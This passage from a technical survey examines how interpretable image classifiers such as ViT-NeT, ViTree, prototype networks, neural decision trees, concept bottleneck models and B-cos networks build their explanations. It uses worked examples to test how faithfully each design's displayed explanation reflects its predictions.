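The term ‖z − Pᵢ‖² is the squared distance d² from ProtoPNet's formula. Because this score can exceed 1, it needs to be brought into the range from 0 to 1 before it can divide the weight between two branches:

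weight to child 2i = N(zᵢ), limited to the range from 0 to 1

weight to child 2i + 1 = 1 − the weight to child 2i

Kim and colleagues number the right child of node i as 2i, although programmers usually give that number to the left child. The choice doesn't affect the calculation, and it matches ProtoTree's convention that going right means the part is present.

The rule for limiting the score matters more, and the formula on Kim and colleagues' slides gives only the limits 0 and 1. Suppose ε is 0.0001. If the program divides each score by the largest possible one, 9.21, a node splits its weight equally when the nearest patch is 0.1 from the prototype. If the program instead counts every score above 1 as 1, the split is equal at a distance of 1.24, and any patch closer than 0.76 sends all the weight to child 2i. So a part can count as clearly present under the second rule but mostly absent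 under the first.

On the way to the next node, the patches pass through a contextual transformer module (CTM), a learned block on each edge of the tree:

zⱼ = CTM(zᵢ)

The module takes in the whole grid and returns a changed one, so the features a ViT-NeT node receives depend on the route through the tree, whereas every node in a ProtoTree receives the same grid. Changing the features along the route presumably helps to tell similar species apart, because each part of the tree can adapt them to the species it has to separate.

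As in ProtoTree, the weight that reaches leaf l, written ρₗ, is the product of the branch weights along its path. Kim and colleagues' formula for this product applies each branch's score after the edge module, but their formula for a node applies it before. In either order, every node below the root compares its prototype with features that at least one module has changed.

Each leaf then computes class scores from the photograph x:

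class scores at leaf l = FC(GMP(zₗ)) + FC(GAP(f(x)))

In this formula, f(x) is the backbone's output before the tree. GMP, or global max pooling, keeps the largest value of each feature across the grid, and GAP, or global average pooling, takes the mean. FC is a layer of weighted sums with one output per class. The full formula also has a normalisation step that rescales the numbers. After softmax, the prediction is the weighted sum over all leaves:

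prediction = Σₗ ρₗ × softmax(class scores at leaf l)

### What the displayed path leaves out

The second term in the leaf formula is the last step of an ordinary classifier, so every leaf contains an ordinary classifier's output, which reaches the prediction without passing through any prototype. This makes it hard to accept Kim and colleagues' claim, in their slides, that the tree faithfully shows the classifier's overall behaviour.

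Suppose, for example, that a tree has two leaves and has to choose between species A, B and C. For one photograph, the backbone term gives A a score of 4 and the others 0. The first leaf's own term adds 1 to A, and the second leaf's adds 1 to B. The first leaf then gives A a probability of 0.99, and the second gives it 0.94. The tree predicts A however it routes the photograph, and moving all the weight from one leaf to the other would change A's probability by only 0.05. A person who saw the path to the first leaf would take the matched part as the reason for the answer, although the answer would have been the same without the match.

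A loss that rewards correct labels would not discourage a network from working like this. The example doesn't show that ViT-NeT works this way, because a trained network might rely heavily on its paths. One could test this by deleting the backbone term from a trained network, or by swapping the two branch weights at every node, and counting how many predictions change.

The leaf's other term isn't readable either, because it depends on hundreds of pooled features. The leaves compute the species predictions, and the prototypes determine only how much each leaf contributes.

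This also removes the global explanation. A printed ProtoTree can show a species under nearly every leaf, but a ViT-NeT leaf can rank one species highest for one photograph and another for the next, so a printed ViT-NeT tree would have no fixed species labels at its leaves. ProtoTree's pruning rule fails for the same reason.

The edge modules make the prototypes harder to compare. Two ProtoTree prototypes with similar vectors respond to similar patches wherever they are in the tree, but in ViT-NeT the same vector could stand for different parts at different depths. A distance of 0.1 could likewise be a close match at one node and a loose one at another. If an edge module mixes the patches again, as a transformer block normally does, a patch's position also becomes a less reliable guide to its contents deeper in the tree.

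Carmichael, Lohit and colleagues (2023) object in *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks* that ViT-NeT omits projection and that its extra layers after the prototype comparison break the link back to pixels. They conclude that ViT-NeT doesn't belong to the same class of model as ProtoPNet. Projection barely moved ProtoTree's prototypes, so omitting it may do little harm if ViT-NeT's prototypes also end up close to real patches. Without projection, though, nothing guarantees that the displayed picture matches the prototype.

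### What the tree adds to the backbone

The journal version, *Neural Tree Decoder for Interpretation of Vision Transformers* (2023), covers five image collections and presents the decoder as a way to resolve the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. Lao and colleagues list ViT-NeT as slightly more accurate than its Swin-B backbone alone, at 91.6% versus 91.2% on CUB and 95.0% versus 94.5% on Stanford Cars. The difference on CUB is about 23 of the 5,794 test photographs.

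Even that small gain may not come from the tree. Lao and colleagues trained a Swin backbone without a tree loss, using the same image preparation as Kim and colleagues, and its own predictions were 91.66% accurate on CUB, matching ViT-NeT.

In a broader comparison, Xue, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *ProtoPFormer*, trained ViT-NeT and several other designs on three smaller transformers, searched for good settings for each, and averaged over six runs. Their third collection, Stanford Dogs, covers 120 breeds. Each table cell gives the figure for the backbone alone, then for ViT-NeT.

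| Backbone | Learned weights (millions) | CUB | Dogs | Cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-Ti | 5.56 → 10.42 | 80.57% → 81.98% | 81.05% → 80.96% | 86.21% → 88.41% |
| DeiT-S | 21.74 → 26.66 | 84.28% → 84.26% | 89.00% → 88.21% | 90.06% → 91.34% |
| CaiT-XXS-24 | 11.80 → 16.32 | 83.95% → 84.51% | 85.62% → 84.67% | 90.19% → 91.54% |

Adding the tree improves accuracy on cars with every backbone and slightly reduces it on dogs, while the results for birds are mixed. A ProtoTree on DeiT-Ti scored 68.50% on CUB, 12 points below the backbone alone. This would be expected if ViT-NeT's accuracy came mainly from the edge modules and the backbone term in its leaves, which ProtoTree lacks. But this is weak evidence, because ProtoTree is hard to train and Xue and colleagues may not have found its best settings.

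Xue and colleagues criticise ViT-NeT for adding many weights and for using the transformer only as a feature extractor. On DeiT-Ti, ViT-NeT's decoder adds 4.86 million weights, nearly doubling the size of the network, while ProtoTree adds only 0.14 million. Most of ViT-NeT's extra weights must therefore be in the edge modules and leaves, where no prototype picture describes them, so they make the network harder to read and increase its memory use.

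The complaint about feature extraction seems weaker as a criticism of readability, since ProtoPNet and ProtoTree use their backbones in the same way. Xue and colleagues were also promoting a rival model, ProtoPFormer, which uses the class token to steer prototypes towards the object. ProtoPFormer beat ViT-NeT on birds and dogs with all three backbones and added far fewer weights, but ViT-NeT did better on cars with two of the three.

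Xue and colleagues' strongest point is that when older prototype designs were applied to the mixed patches of transformer backbones, they often matched the background, and their matches were scattered over the picture. In the paper's DeiT-S examples, ViT-NeT's prototypes matched grass for two dog breeds. Xue and colleagues think the network learned that dogs often appear on grass. If so, the picture correctly shows a flaw in what the network learned.

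Schaffer and colleagues found that in DeiT-S, background patches usually score higher for the correct class than the object does. This suggests another explanation, that the grass patches may have matched because they contained information about the dog. If so, the picture hides the real evidence, since the same region would be highlighted either way. Replacing the grass in the photograph and checking whether the match remains would help to distinguish the two explanations.

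### ViTree: choosing patches along a single path

Lao and colleagues designed ViTree to avoid both prototypes and the sum over many leaves. They argue that a patch from the photograph itself is easier to understand than a prototype, which has no direct link to the raw data, and that a soft tree loses the clarity of a single path.

ViTree starts by averaging the backbone's patches into a vector that summarises the whole photograph. Each node below the root uses its parent's vector to give every latent patch an attention weight, then selects the patch with the highest weight. A few learned layers combine that patch with the parent's vector to produce the node's vector. After six levels, another learned layer compares the vectors at the leaves and picks one leaf. The explanation shows, in order, the patches that the network selected on the path to that leaf.

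ViTree's result looks like a path through a decision tree, but the nodes contain no tests. The network computes the vectors at all the leaves before choosing among them, so no selected patch explains why the path turned one way. Lao and colleagues credit ViTree with a transparent router in place of a black-box network, but that is hard to reconcile with a learned layer that scores leaf vectors. A six-level binary tree also has at most 64 leaves, too few for each of the 200 species to have its own, so the prediction has to come from the leaf's vector, as in ViT-NeT.

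The final prediction also combines the tree's class scores with the backbone's own, in a learned proportion, so here too the path through the tree accounts for only part of the prediction.

ViTree reached 92.0% on CUB and 95.1% on Stanford Cars. Lao and colleagues then varied how the model uses its leaves on CUB:

| Use of the leaves | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One leaf, chosen by learned weights (the standard version) | 92.03% |
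| All leaves, combined with learned weights | 91.40% |
| One leaf, chosen by similarities along the path | 91.73% |
| All leaves, combined with similarities along the path | 91.52% |
| Plain average of all leaves | 91.57% |

They take this as evidence that a single path is sufficient, and using only one doesn't reduce accuracy. But a plain average, which doesn't choose between paths, is only about half a percentage point worse, and the backbone trained without the tree loss, at 91.66%, is more accurate than three of the five versions. The choice of path seems to contribute little to the accuracy.

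ViTree's patches fall mostly on the bird but sometimes on the background. Lao and colleagues asked ChatGPT to list the features that distinguish each species, and found that the patches agreed well with its answers. They attribute the background patches to habitat, since bobolinks, for example, live in grassland. That is plausible, but the patches come from the backbone's output, after attention has mixed information between them. A patch over grass may therefore have been useful because it contained information about the bird.

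Lao and colleagues also tested ViTree's explanations on people. In the first survey, participants looked at training photographs to get a sense of the birds, then saw a test photograph with the model's path and judged its reasoning. In 470 of 671 responses, or 70%, they said they understood the path. Those who did not tended to object to the model's use of the background. The survey included only photographs the model had classified correctly. It also measured whether people felt they understood, which is easier than predicting what the model will do.

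In the second survey, participants saw three photographs, one of them misclassified. They saw the paths but not the predicted labels, and had to identify the misclassified one. They succeeded in 421 of 513 responses (82%), compared with the 33% expected from guessing.

Lao and colleagues then paired misclassified photographs with pictures of the species that the model had chosen, and showed people the pairs without any paths. People judged that the two birds belonged to the same species in 73% of 726 responses, compared with 75% of 264 responses for pairs that did show the same species. The model's mistakes therefore tend to be ones that people would make too.

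The two results together can't support Lao and colleagues' conclusion that people can spot the model's errors when they have the path and tend to repeat them when they don't. Finding the odd case among three photographs is a different task from deciding whether two birds match. To measure what the paths contributed, a second group would have to look for the mistake in the same sets of three without the paths. Even without paths, people might pick out a misclassified bird because it is partly hidden or in an unusual pose.

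## Which other networks have a readable structure built in?

ProtoTree and ViT-NeT both arrange prototypes in a tree, but a network can use either one alone. All such designs need units that a person can understand and a rule for combining them into a prediction. A unit may be a prototype, a named concept such as "black wing", a small region of the image, or a linear map, which is a set of weights that multiply the input directly. Most designs combine their units in a tree or a weighted sum. A few use if-then rules, which are similar to trees because each path from the root to a leaf is a rule such as "if this part is present and that one is absent, predict this species".

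Rule-based networks are older than deep learning. Sethi developed the entropy net around 1990, as Li, Song and colleagues (2022) describe in a survey of methods that join neural networks with decision trees. It is a three-layer network built from a finished decision tree. Each unit in the bottom layer performs one of the tree's tests, each unit in the middle layer checks whether an input passes all the tests on one path, and each output unit checks whether any path to its class succeeded. Training then softens the "and" and "or" checks but leaves the tests alone, so they stay readable. This works for tables with meaningful columns, but for photographs the network has to learn the tests as well.

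### Trees without prototypes

Kontschieder, Fiterau and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Neural Decision Forests*, replaced the last layer of an image classifier with a group of soft trees. Each node computes a weighted sum f of the backbone's features and squeezes it into the range from 0 to 1:

weight to the left = 1 / (1 + exp(−f))

The leaves hold fixed class probabilities, which the model averages to make a prediction, as a soft ProtoTree does. ProtoTree's credit-sharing rule for the leaves also comes from this work. Kontschieder and colleagues prove that, while the branch weights stay fixed, each round of the rule lowers the training error until the error levels off.

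Kontschieder and colleagues aimed for accuracy, and a person can read very little from the resulting model. Each node computes a weighted sum of hundreds of features that have no names or pictures. The largest model has 30 trees of depth 15, or at least about half a million nodes. Hehn, Kooij and Hamprecht (2019), in *End-to-End Learning of Decision Trees and Forests*, object that soft routing gives up one of the main attractions of a decision tree, the single short path. The loss may be smaller in practice, since Kontschieder and colleagues found that most branch weights were close to 0 or 1 by the end of training.

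A short path still doesn't help if nobody knows what its tests check. *Visualizing the decision-making process in deep neural decision forest* (2019) addresses this by taking the derivative of a node's branch weight with respect to each pixel, which gives a saliency map for that node. The tree's shape is built in, but interpreting each test relies on a post-hoc method.

Frosst and Hinton (2017), in *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree*, made the tests visible by removing the backbone. Each node has a filter with one weight per pixel, so one can print the filter as a picture. The node's branch weight depends on the weighted sum of the pixels. In a tree trained on MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits, one of the lower nodes only has to separate 3s from 8s. Its filter responds to ink in the two places where extra strokes would turn a 3 into an 8. The prediction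 comes from the single most probable leaf, so the full explanation is the list of filters on one path. Averaging all the leaves was slightly more accurate, but the explanation would then have included every filter in the tree.

Such a tree learns poorly from labels alone, partly because its lower nodes receive few of the training images. Frosst and Hinton therefore used distillation, first training a convolutional network and then training the tree on a mixture of the true labels and the network's predicted probabilities. On MNIST, a tree of depth 8 reached 94.45% accuracy without distillation and 96.76% with it, while the network reached 99.21%. Distillation closed about half the gap, but the tree still made four times as many errors as the network.

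Frosst and Hinton train a tree to copy a network, then discard the network and use the tree to make the predictions. The explanation therefore describes the model that makes the predictions, and the gap between tree and network reduces accuracy rather than faithfulness. TREPAN, an algorithm from the 1990s that Li and colleagues describe, instead builds a tree to explain a network that stays in use, so it is the kind of surrogate that Rudin criticises. Frosst and Hinton's method probably wouldn't work for CUB, though. Digits sit in the middle of the image at a similar size, whereas a pixel filter for a bird's head would miss the same head a little further to the left.

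*Adaptive Neural Trees* (Tanno, Arulkumaran and colleagues, 2018) instead puts small networks throughout the tree. One at each node sets the branch weights, one on each edge changes the features, and one at each leaf predicts the class. ViT-NeT has much the same layout, with prototypes at the nodes. Adaptive neural trees also grow during training. At each leaf, the program tries two changes, adding a split and adding another layer to the incoming edge. It keeps whichever most reduces the error on held-out images, or neither if neither helps.

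A person can see which classes an adaptive neural tree sends down which branch. On CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes, one tree separated natural from man-made objects, then road vehicles from other vehicles. But these splits don't show what each node responded to. A node that separates animals from vehicles might be testing for fur or for green backgrounds.

Tanno and colleagues also measured how much each component contributes. Their best tree grown from scratch had an error of 8.31% on CIFAR-10. The error was 9.29% without branches, which makes the tree an ordinary chain of layers, and 39.29% without the networks on the edges. The edge networks, which are not readable, therefore add about 31 percentage points of accuracy, while the visible branching adds only about one.

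### Naming the nodes afterwards

Neural-backed decision trees start from a finished classifier. An ordinary network's last layer has one weight vector per class, and Wan, Dunlap and colleagues (2020), in *NBDT*, use these vectors to build the tree. A clustering program repeatedly joins the most similar classes or groups until they all hang from one root. Each inner node then receives the average of the weight vectors of the classes below it. If x is the backbone's feature vector and a node's children have the vectors n₁ and n₂, the node computes

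weight to child 1 = 1 / (1 + exp(−(n₁ − n₂) · x))

So each node tests whether the features look more like the average class on one side or the other. Each leaf stands for one class, and the network predicts the class whose leaf has the highest product of branch weights. Wan and colleagues then retrain the network with an extra loss on the tree's predictions. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, this gave an accuracy of 82.97%, slightly above the original network's 82.09%.

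The nodes are named last, using WordNet, a hierarchy of English nouns. Each node receives the name of the nearest ancestor that all its classes share, so a node above "dog" and "cat" becomes "mammal". The network doesn't use these names, and some don't fit their nodes. Wan and colleagues give the example of fish and boats, which the network may group because both appear in water, although WordNet has no suitable noun for the pair. They also tried building the tree from WordNet itself, which would make every name correct. With a smaller network on CIFAR-100, this tree was less accurate than the one built from the weights (74.08% compared with 77.09%).

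Wan and colleagues tested the node names on photographs of classes that the network had never seen. For example, they checked whether a node named "animal or vehicle" sent turtles to the animal side. The tree chose the right side more often than the original network did, by at least 8 percentage points and by 16 at a node for carnivores and hoofed animals. This result supports the names, but the test doesn't reveal which visual features the nodes use.

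### Prototypes on a shorter scoring sheet

Prototypes have the advantage that each test comes with a picture. Two designs keep ProtoPNet's weighted sum but let classes share prototypes. ProtoPShare merges prototypes after training a ProtoPNet, while ProtoPool starts with a common pool and learns by gradient descent which prototypes each class should use. PIP-Net, another prototype network, also lets classes share, and it limits how many prototypes matter for any one photograph. Nauta, Schlötterer and colleagues (2023), in *PIP-Net*, compare the sizes on CUB:

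| Model | Accuracy | Prototypes in the model | Prototypes used for one photograph |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 79.2% | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| ProtoPShare | 74.7% | 400 | 400 |
| ProtoPool | 85.5% | 202 | 202 |
| ProtoTree | 82.2% | 202 | 8.3 |
| PIP-Net (ConvNeXt backbone) | 84.3% | 495 | 10 |

The accuracies aren't directly comparable because the backbones differ. The sizes show that sharing prototypes makes the model smaller but still leaves a long sum for each photograph. The ten prototypes counted for PIP-Net are those with a score above 0.1, so its full sum has more terms, though the others are small. Only about four of the ten count towards the predicted class.

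PIP-Net uses each number in a latent patch as the score for one prototype, so it has no separate prototype vectors. With a ConvNeXt backbone, a recent convolutional network, each patch has 768 scores. A softmax makes a patch's scores add up to one, so a patch that strongly matches one prototype can't strongly match another. The network keeps each prototype's highest score anywhere in the photograph. Each class score is a weighted sum of these highest scores, as in ProtoPNet, but with no negative weights.

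Training starts without class labels. The program makes two altered versions of a photograph, which a person would still consider alike, and compares the scores p and q of corresponding patches:

alignment loss = −log(p · q)

If both patches give all their weight to the same prototype, the loss is zero. If they score (0.9, 0.1) and (0.8, 0.2) on two prototypes and zero on the rest, the loss is 0.30. If both spread their weight evenly over 768 prototypes, it is 6.64. Assigning every patch to the same prototype would also bring the loss to zero, so another penalty applies to any prototype missing from a whole batch of photographs. Repeated appearances barely reduce this penalty further, because some things, such as sky, are naturally more common than others. This pretraining should make a prototype's matches look alike to people, which ProtoPNet's and ProtoTree's training does not directly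 encourage.

Afterwards, the network trains on class labels too, with a change to the scores that keeps the sheet short. Suppose three classes score 1.2, 6.5 and 2.1. The softmax gives the middle class a probability of 0.98, so shrinking the irrelevant weights behind the other two scores would barely reduce the loss. Nauta and colleagues replace each score s with log(s² + 1) during training. This lowers the middle class's probability to 0.85, so pushing the other scores towards zero reduces the loss more. More than 99% of the final weights are zero. For predictions, the network uses the original scores.

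Since no part can count against a class, a photograph with none of the parts the network has learned scores near zero for every class, and the network can withhold a prediction. Nauta and colleagues tested this with a PIP-Net trained on cats and dogs. With thresholds that accepted 95% of the pet photographs, the network accepted 0.9% of car photographs and 12.9% of bird photographs.

A missing feature can still affect the result indirectly. Suppose two species have yellow throats, but only species A has a wing bar. The throat might add 2 points to A's score and 3 to B's, and the wing bar might add 2 more to A's. A yellow-throated bird with the bar then scores 4 for A and 3 for B, while one without it scores 2 for A and 3 for B. In the second case B wins because the bar is missing, but B's scoring sheet shows only the yellow throat.

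PIP-Net also omits projection, because it has no prototype vector to replace. The software illustrates a prototype with the training patches that score highest on it. These patches are examples of what produces a high score, whereas a ProtoTree compares new photographs with the pictured patch itself.

### Prototypes in pieces, and one prototype at a time

A rectangular section of a photograph often contains several features, and a part can change shape with a bird's pose. *Interpretable Image Classification with Adaptive Prototype-based Vision Transformers* (Ma, Donnelly et al., 2024) addresses both problems with ProtoViT, in which each prototype consists of several sub-prototypes. ProtoViT first pairs the sub-prototype and latent patch that have the highest cosine similarity, and removes both from further matching. It then repeats this with the remaining sub-prototypes, considering only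 patches near the one it has just chosen, until every sub-prototype has a patch. The matched patches can therefore follow a bent neck or a spread wing without scattering across the image.

Some parts need fewer pieces than others, so training can switch some off, and the program rescales the total to compensate. If a prototype keeps three of four pieces and they match with similarities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, its score is 2.4 × 4/3 = 3.2. Ma and colleagues keep ProtoPNet's projection, so each piece ends up equal to a latent patch from a training photograph.

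However, ProtoViT subtracts the transformer's class token from every patch before comparing the patches with its prototypes. The class token summarises the whole photograph, so every supposedly local match also depends on the rest of the picture. The subtraction seems to matter, because accuracy drops substantially without it.

*ProtoSolo* (Peng, He and Chen, 2025) shortens the explanation by scoring each class only on the best match among its ten prototypes. The explanation for a class is then a single prototype and the matching features. Explaining why the model chose one species over the other 199 still takes 200 such matches, one per species.

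A single prototype must hold a lot of information if the decision depends on it alone, so Peng and colleagues changed what a prototype describes. Their backbone produces 64 feature maps, each a 7 by 7 grid of one feature's strength across the photograph. ProtoSolo compares a prototype with one feature at all 49 positions, where ProtoPNet compares it with all the features at one position, and takes the best match among the 64 maps.

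This makes the prototype much harder to interpret than its picture suggests. It records *where* a feature was strong but not *which* feature it was. In principle, a prototype could match the map of a beak detector in one photograph and the map of a leaf detector in another, if both were strong in the same places. Training may prevent this, but the formula does not rule it out. The comparison also depends on position, so moving the bird can change the match. Peng and colleagues used photographs cropped to the object, which reduces this problem.

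They also leave out projection, after finding that their prototypes and ProtoPNet's stayed very similar to real training features without it. This agrees with the tiny distances measured for ProtoTree, but both results come from particular trained networks, and the similarity would need checking for each new one.

*OPAL* (Carretero, Angulo and colleagues, 2026) simplifies training by fixing the prototypes in advance. ProtoPNet learns its features and prototypes together, so each has to keep adjusting to changes in the other. In OPAL, each class has a few output channels of its own, perhaps three, and each channel acts as one prototype. As in PIP-Net, the network applies a softmax across the channels at every position and keeps each channel's highest value. It then scales the vector of these values to unit length and picks the class whose fixed reference vector is closest. Training takes one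 stage and uses only the usual cross-entropy loss.

OPAL adds up the values of each class's own channels with equal weights and picks the class with the highest total, which is about as easy to check as a weighted sum can be. This works because, for vectors of length one, the closest reference vector is the one with the largest dot product. A class's reference vector has the same value in each of its own channels and zero elsewhere, so the dot product is the sum of the class's channel values times a constant that is the same for every class. If species A's three channels reach 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1 and species B's reach 0.6, 0.6 and 0.5, OPAL picks A because its total is 1.8 and B's is 1.7.

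The drawback is that classes can't share prototypes. Two species with the same red chest need separate channels for it, and these compete for the same patch. This may make the network rely more on details that differ between the species, but it can also make a feature both birds clearly have show up as evidence for only one of them. Because the prototypes are fixed directions with no training image attached, OPAL's standard explanation highlights regions of the new photograph without showing what they resemble.

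### Named concepts and what leaks through them

With any prototype, the reader has to guess what the picture stands for. A concept bottleneck model instead predicts named concepts from the image, then predicts the class from those concepts. Koh and colleagues introduced the best-known version in 2020. A reader can see which concepts the model found, correct a wrong one by hand, and see how the predicted class changes. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) explains that the training images usually need a label for every concept as well as for the class.

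The main criticism is that the scores can carry more information than their names suggest, a problem known as leakage. Suppose species A and B both have black wings. The concept predictor could give "black wing" a probability of 0.91 for photographs of A and 0.97 for photographs of B. Both round to "yes", so the concept predictor is perfectly accurate, but the next step can use the difference to tell the species apart. The reader would conclude that wing colour identified the bird, even though both species have the same wing colour.

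This can happen whether developers train the two steps together or one after the other. According to *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022), Margeloiu and colleagues showed this for joint training and Mahinpei and colleagues for separate training, both in 2021. The paper also illustrates how a model can classify accurately through concepts that carry no information about the class.

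To measure leakage, *CBM-Bench* (2026) compares each predicted concept with the true one:

leakage of a concept = (I(predicted concept; class) − I(true concept; class)) / H(class), or zero if this is negative

H(class) is the uncertainty about the class before seeing anything. I, the mutual information, is how much of that uncertainty a concept removes. The example has equal numbers of A and B, so the uncertainty is one bit. The true concept removes none of it, because all the birds have black wings. The predicted score removes all of it, so the leakage is 1, the maximum.

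A low value on this measure can be misleading. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) applied it to four designs, with one training run each. An ordinary concept bottleneck scored 0.052 and a probabilistic version scored 0.108. A design named ECBM scored only 0.002, but this is because it predicts the class from the image, bypassing its concepts. ViT-NeT's leaves have the same kind of bypass, since they add an ordinary classifier's output to the result.

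*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) uses a more direct test. It gives each training image the concept labels of another randomly chosen image and retrains the model. The labels still form realistic combinations but are unrelated to the image. A model that relies on what its concepts mean should then do no better than guessing (10% on CIFAR-10 and 1% on CIFAR-100). The paper's own model, which accounts for how concepts depend on each other, showed no sign of leakage. A "label-free" model, which uses no human concept labels, leaked strongly because its last layer can use class information in the continuous concept scores.

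One remedy is to round every score to yes or no before predicting the class. This removes the difference between 0.91 and 0.97, but *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* notes that leakage can persist even without soft scores. For example, a jointly trained model could output "no" for "black wing" on one of the two species. That would be easier to catch because the concept itself would be wrong.

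*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) argues that some leakage is benign and can be useful, since predicting from the concepts alone can greatly reduce accuracy. If the list has no concept that separates two species, a model without leakage can't separate them either. This is a good argument about accuracy, but the reader still sees "black wing" as the reason for a decision that depended on something else. A better solution might be to add the missing concept, or at least to show how much of the score came from outside the list.

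Prototype scores could leak in the same way. *Birds look like cars* (2025) uses a common notation to describe both kinds of network as turning an image into a short list of scores and classifying from that list. ProtoPNet's similarity scores are continuous, so small differences between them can carry information that the pictures don't show. The formula above can't measure this leakage because a prototype has no true label to compare with. A ProtoTree that follows the greedy path can leak much less, because each test passes on only a yes or a no, and a bird's path has about eight tests.

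### Adding up regions and pixels

Some designs give up on parts and concepts and only guarantee that the evidence adds up. BagNet classifies an image by summing evidence from small regions. Its mechanism is easiest to see from an ordinary classifier, which averages the latent patches and then computes a weighted sum for each class. Swapping these two steps gives the same answer:

class score = w · (average of the patches) = average of (w · each patch)

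Every ordinary classifier of this kind is therefore a sum of scores from its patches. But each latent patch in a deep network can depend on most or all of the photograph, so its score can't be attributed to one region. BagNet changes the backbone so that each patch has a small receptive field. If the field is 33 by 33 pixels, nothing outside that square can affect the patch's score.

A person can see exactly how many points each region added for each class, but not why. The sum ignores how the regions are arranged, so swapping two patch scores doesn't change the total, and a network like this can't detect whether the beak is attached to the head.

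In *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie built a similar model from a transformer. In their Hindered Transformer, patches never attend to each other. Only the class token collects information from them, and no later layer mixes what it has collected. The final class score is therefore a sum of contributions from single patches. The separation isn't complete, because the class token's attention weights depend on all the patches. Each contribution's content comes from one region, but its weight can change when another part of the photograph changes. The network also merges neighbouring patches as it gets deeper, which makes it more powerful and the regions larger.

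B-cos networks go down to single pixels. An ordinary unit multiplies its input x by weights w and adds up the result. A B-cos unit, whose weights have length one, also scales the sum by how closely the input and weights point in the same direction:

output = (w · x) × |cos(w, x)|^(B − 1)

When B = 2, an input of length one produces an output of 0.81 if its cosine with the weights is 0.9, but only 0.09 if the cosine is 0.3. The weights therefore have to resemble the input to produce a strong output.

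For any one photograph, the scaling factor is fixed, so each layer multiplies its input by a known matrix of weights. Multiplying these matrices together gives a single matrix, W(x), and the class scores equal W(x) times the pixels. The software explains a score by showing how much each pixel contributed, and the contributions add up exactly to the score.

Many ordinary networks are also exactly linear for a given photograph, apart from some constants, because their units either pass a value on or set it to zero. Their tables usually look like noise, whereas a B-cos table tends to look like the object because B-cos pushes the weights to resemble the input. But W(x) changes with the photograph, so the contributions don't show what would happen if a pixel were different. Jeanneret and colleagues add that the transformer version still starts with convolutional layers.

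### The designs side by side

| Design | Readable unit | How units combine | Labels needed | What a person can read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep neural decision forest | None (a weighted sum of features) | Average over many soft trees | Class | The shape of the trees |
| Distilled soft tree | Pixel filter | Tree, most probable path | Class, plus a trained network's predictions | Each filter on the path, as a picture |
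| Adaptive neural tree | None (a small network per node) | Tree | Class | Which classes take which branch |
| Neural-backed decision tree | Group of classes | Tree | Class, plus WordNet for the names | The grouping, and names added afterwards |
| ProtoTree | Prototype | Tree | Class | Pictured tests and the class at each leaf |
| ViT-NeT | Prototype | Soft tree with a classifier at each leaf | Class | Pictured prototypes on a path, but not the leaf's calculation |
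| ProtoPNet, ProtoPShare, ProtoPool | Prototype | Weighted sum | Class | Pictured parts and their points |
| PIP-Net | Prototype (one backbone channel) | Weighted sum without negative weights | Class | A short list of parts and their points |
| ProtoViT | Prototype made of several patches | Weighted sum | Class | Pictured pieces of each part and their points |
| ProtoSolo | Layout of one feature | Best match per class | Class | One match for each class |
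| OPAL | Fixed channel | Equal-weight sum | Class | The regions that supplied each score |
| Concept bottleneck model | Named concept | Usually a weighted sum | Class and, usually, every concept | Words and their scores, which may leak |
| BagNet | Small region | Sum | Class | Points from each region |
| Hindered Transformer | Image patch | Sum over patches and layers | Class | Points from each patch |
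| B-cos network | Linear map for one image | Sum over pixels | Class | Each pixel's exact contribution |

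## What does the architecture guarantee about the explanation?

Designers often describe prototype explanations as faithful by design. The claim rests on the fact that, in ProtoPNet and ProtoTree, a photograph can affect the prediction only through its similarity scores. Elhadri and colleagues call the prototype layer a bottleneck for this reason. Anyone with all the scores and the final weights or leaves could recompute the prediction without the photograph or the backbone. ViT-NeT lacks this property, because its leaves also use the backbone's output directly.

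The architecture therefore guarantees only that, given these scores, the network must predict this class. Users rarely see all the scores, so it matters whether the ones they see are enough to determine the class.

### When the displayed path fixes the class

In a ProtoTree that follows the greedy path, about eight tests determine which leaf an image reaches, and that leaf predicts one species. The distances to the other 190 or so prototypes could take any value without changing the prediction.

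A single path only approximates a soft tree. Its fidelity is close to 100% on CUB, but that is an average and doesn't guarantee that the path and the full tree agree on a particular photograph. Sometimes the weight and probabilities at the path's leaf are enough to guarantee it. In the three-node example, the right-right leaf receives a weight of 0.72 and gives species A a probability of 0.90, so A's total must be at least 0.648, whatever the other leaves predict. B's total can be at most 0.316, even if all the remaining weight goes to leaves that give B a probability of 1, so the soft tree must choose A. If the displayed leaf received a weight of only 0.428, the other leaves could change the answer, and the path alone would not be enough to establish it. Software could run this check for every photograph.

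Reproducing an ensemble's prediction requires the paths from all its trees, though fewer are sometimes enough to determine the predicted class. If three trees in an ensemble of five reach leaves that give the same species a probability of 0.99, that species' average probability across the five trees is at least 0.594, and no other species can have a higher one.

A path can also contain unnecessary tests. Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022), in *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees*, prove that their number can be arbitrarily large, even in the smallest tree that represents a given function. Suppose a medical tree tests age first and blood pressure second, and recommends treatment for high blood pressure whatever the patient's age. The path for an older patient with high blood pressure includes the age test, although age doesn't affect the recommendation for that patient.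 Izza and colleagues found such tests in trees from many textbooks and public data sets.

A pruned ProtoTree probably has very few redundant answers, meaning answers that could be reversed without changing the predicted species. An answer can be redundant only if at least two leaves predict the same species, and after pruning there is about one leaf per species. If each species has only one leaf, reversing any answer on the path leads to a different species.

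### What the path leaves out

The software can show the matching patch when a test finds its part, but it has no patch to show when the answer is "absent". All 49 patches were more than 0.693 from the prototype, so a person who wants to check the answer has to search the whole photograph. The path looks the same whether the part is missing from the bird, hidden behind a branch, or visible but not recognised by the backbone.

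In one of Nauta and colleagues' trees, a node separates the grey catbird from the black tern by checking for green foliage, since the tern usually has sky or water around it in the training photographs. The node's evidence for a tern is the absence of foliage, which reveals nothing about the bird. Nauta and colleagues count the use of absent parts as an advantage because it reduces the number of prototypes and resembles human reasoning. It shortens explanations but makes them harder to check.

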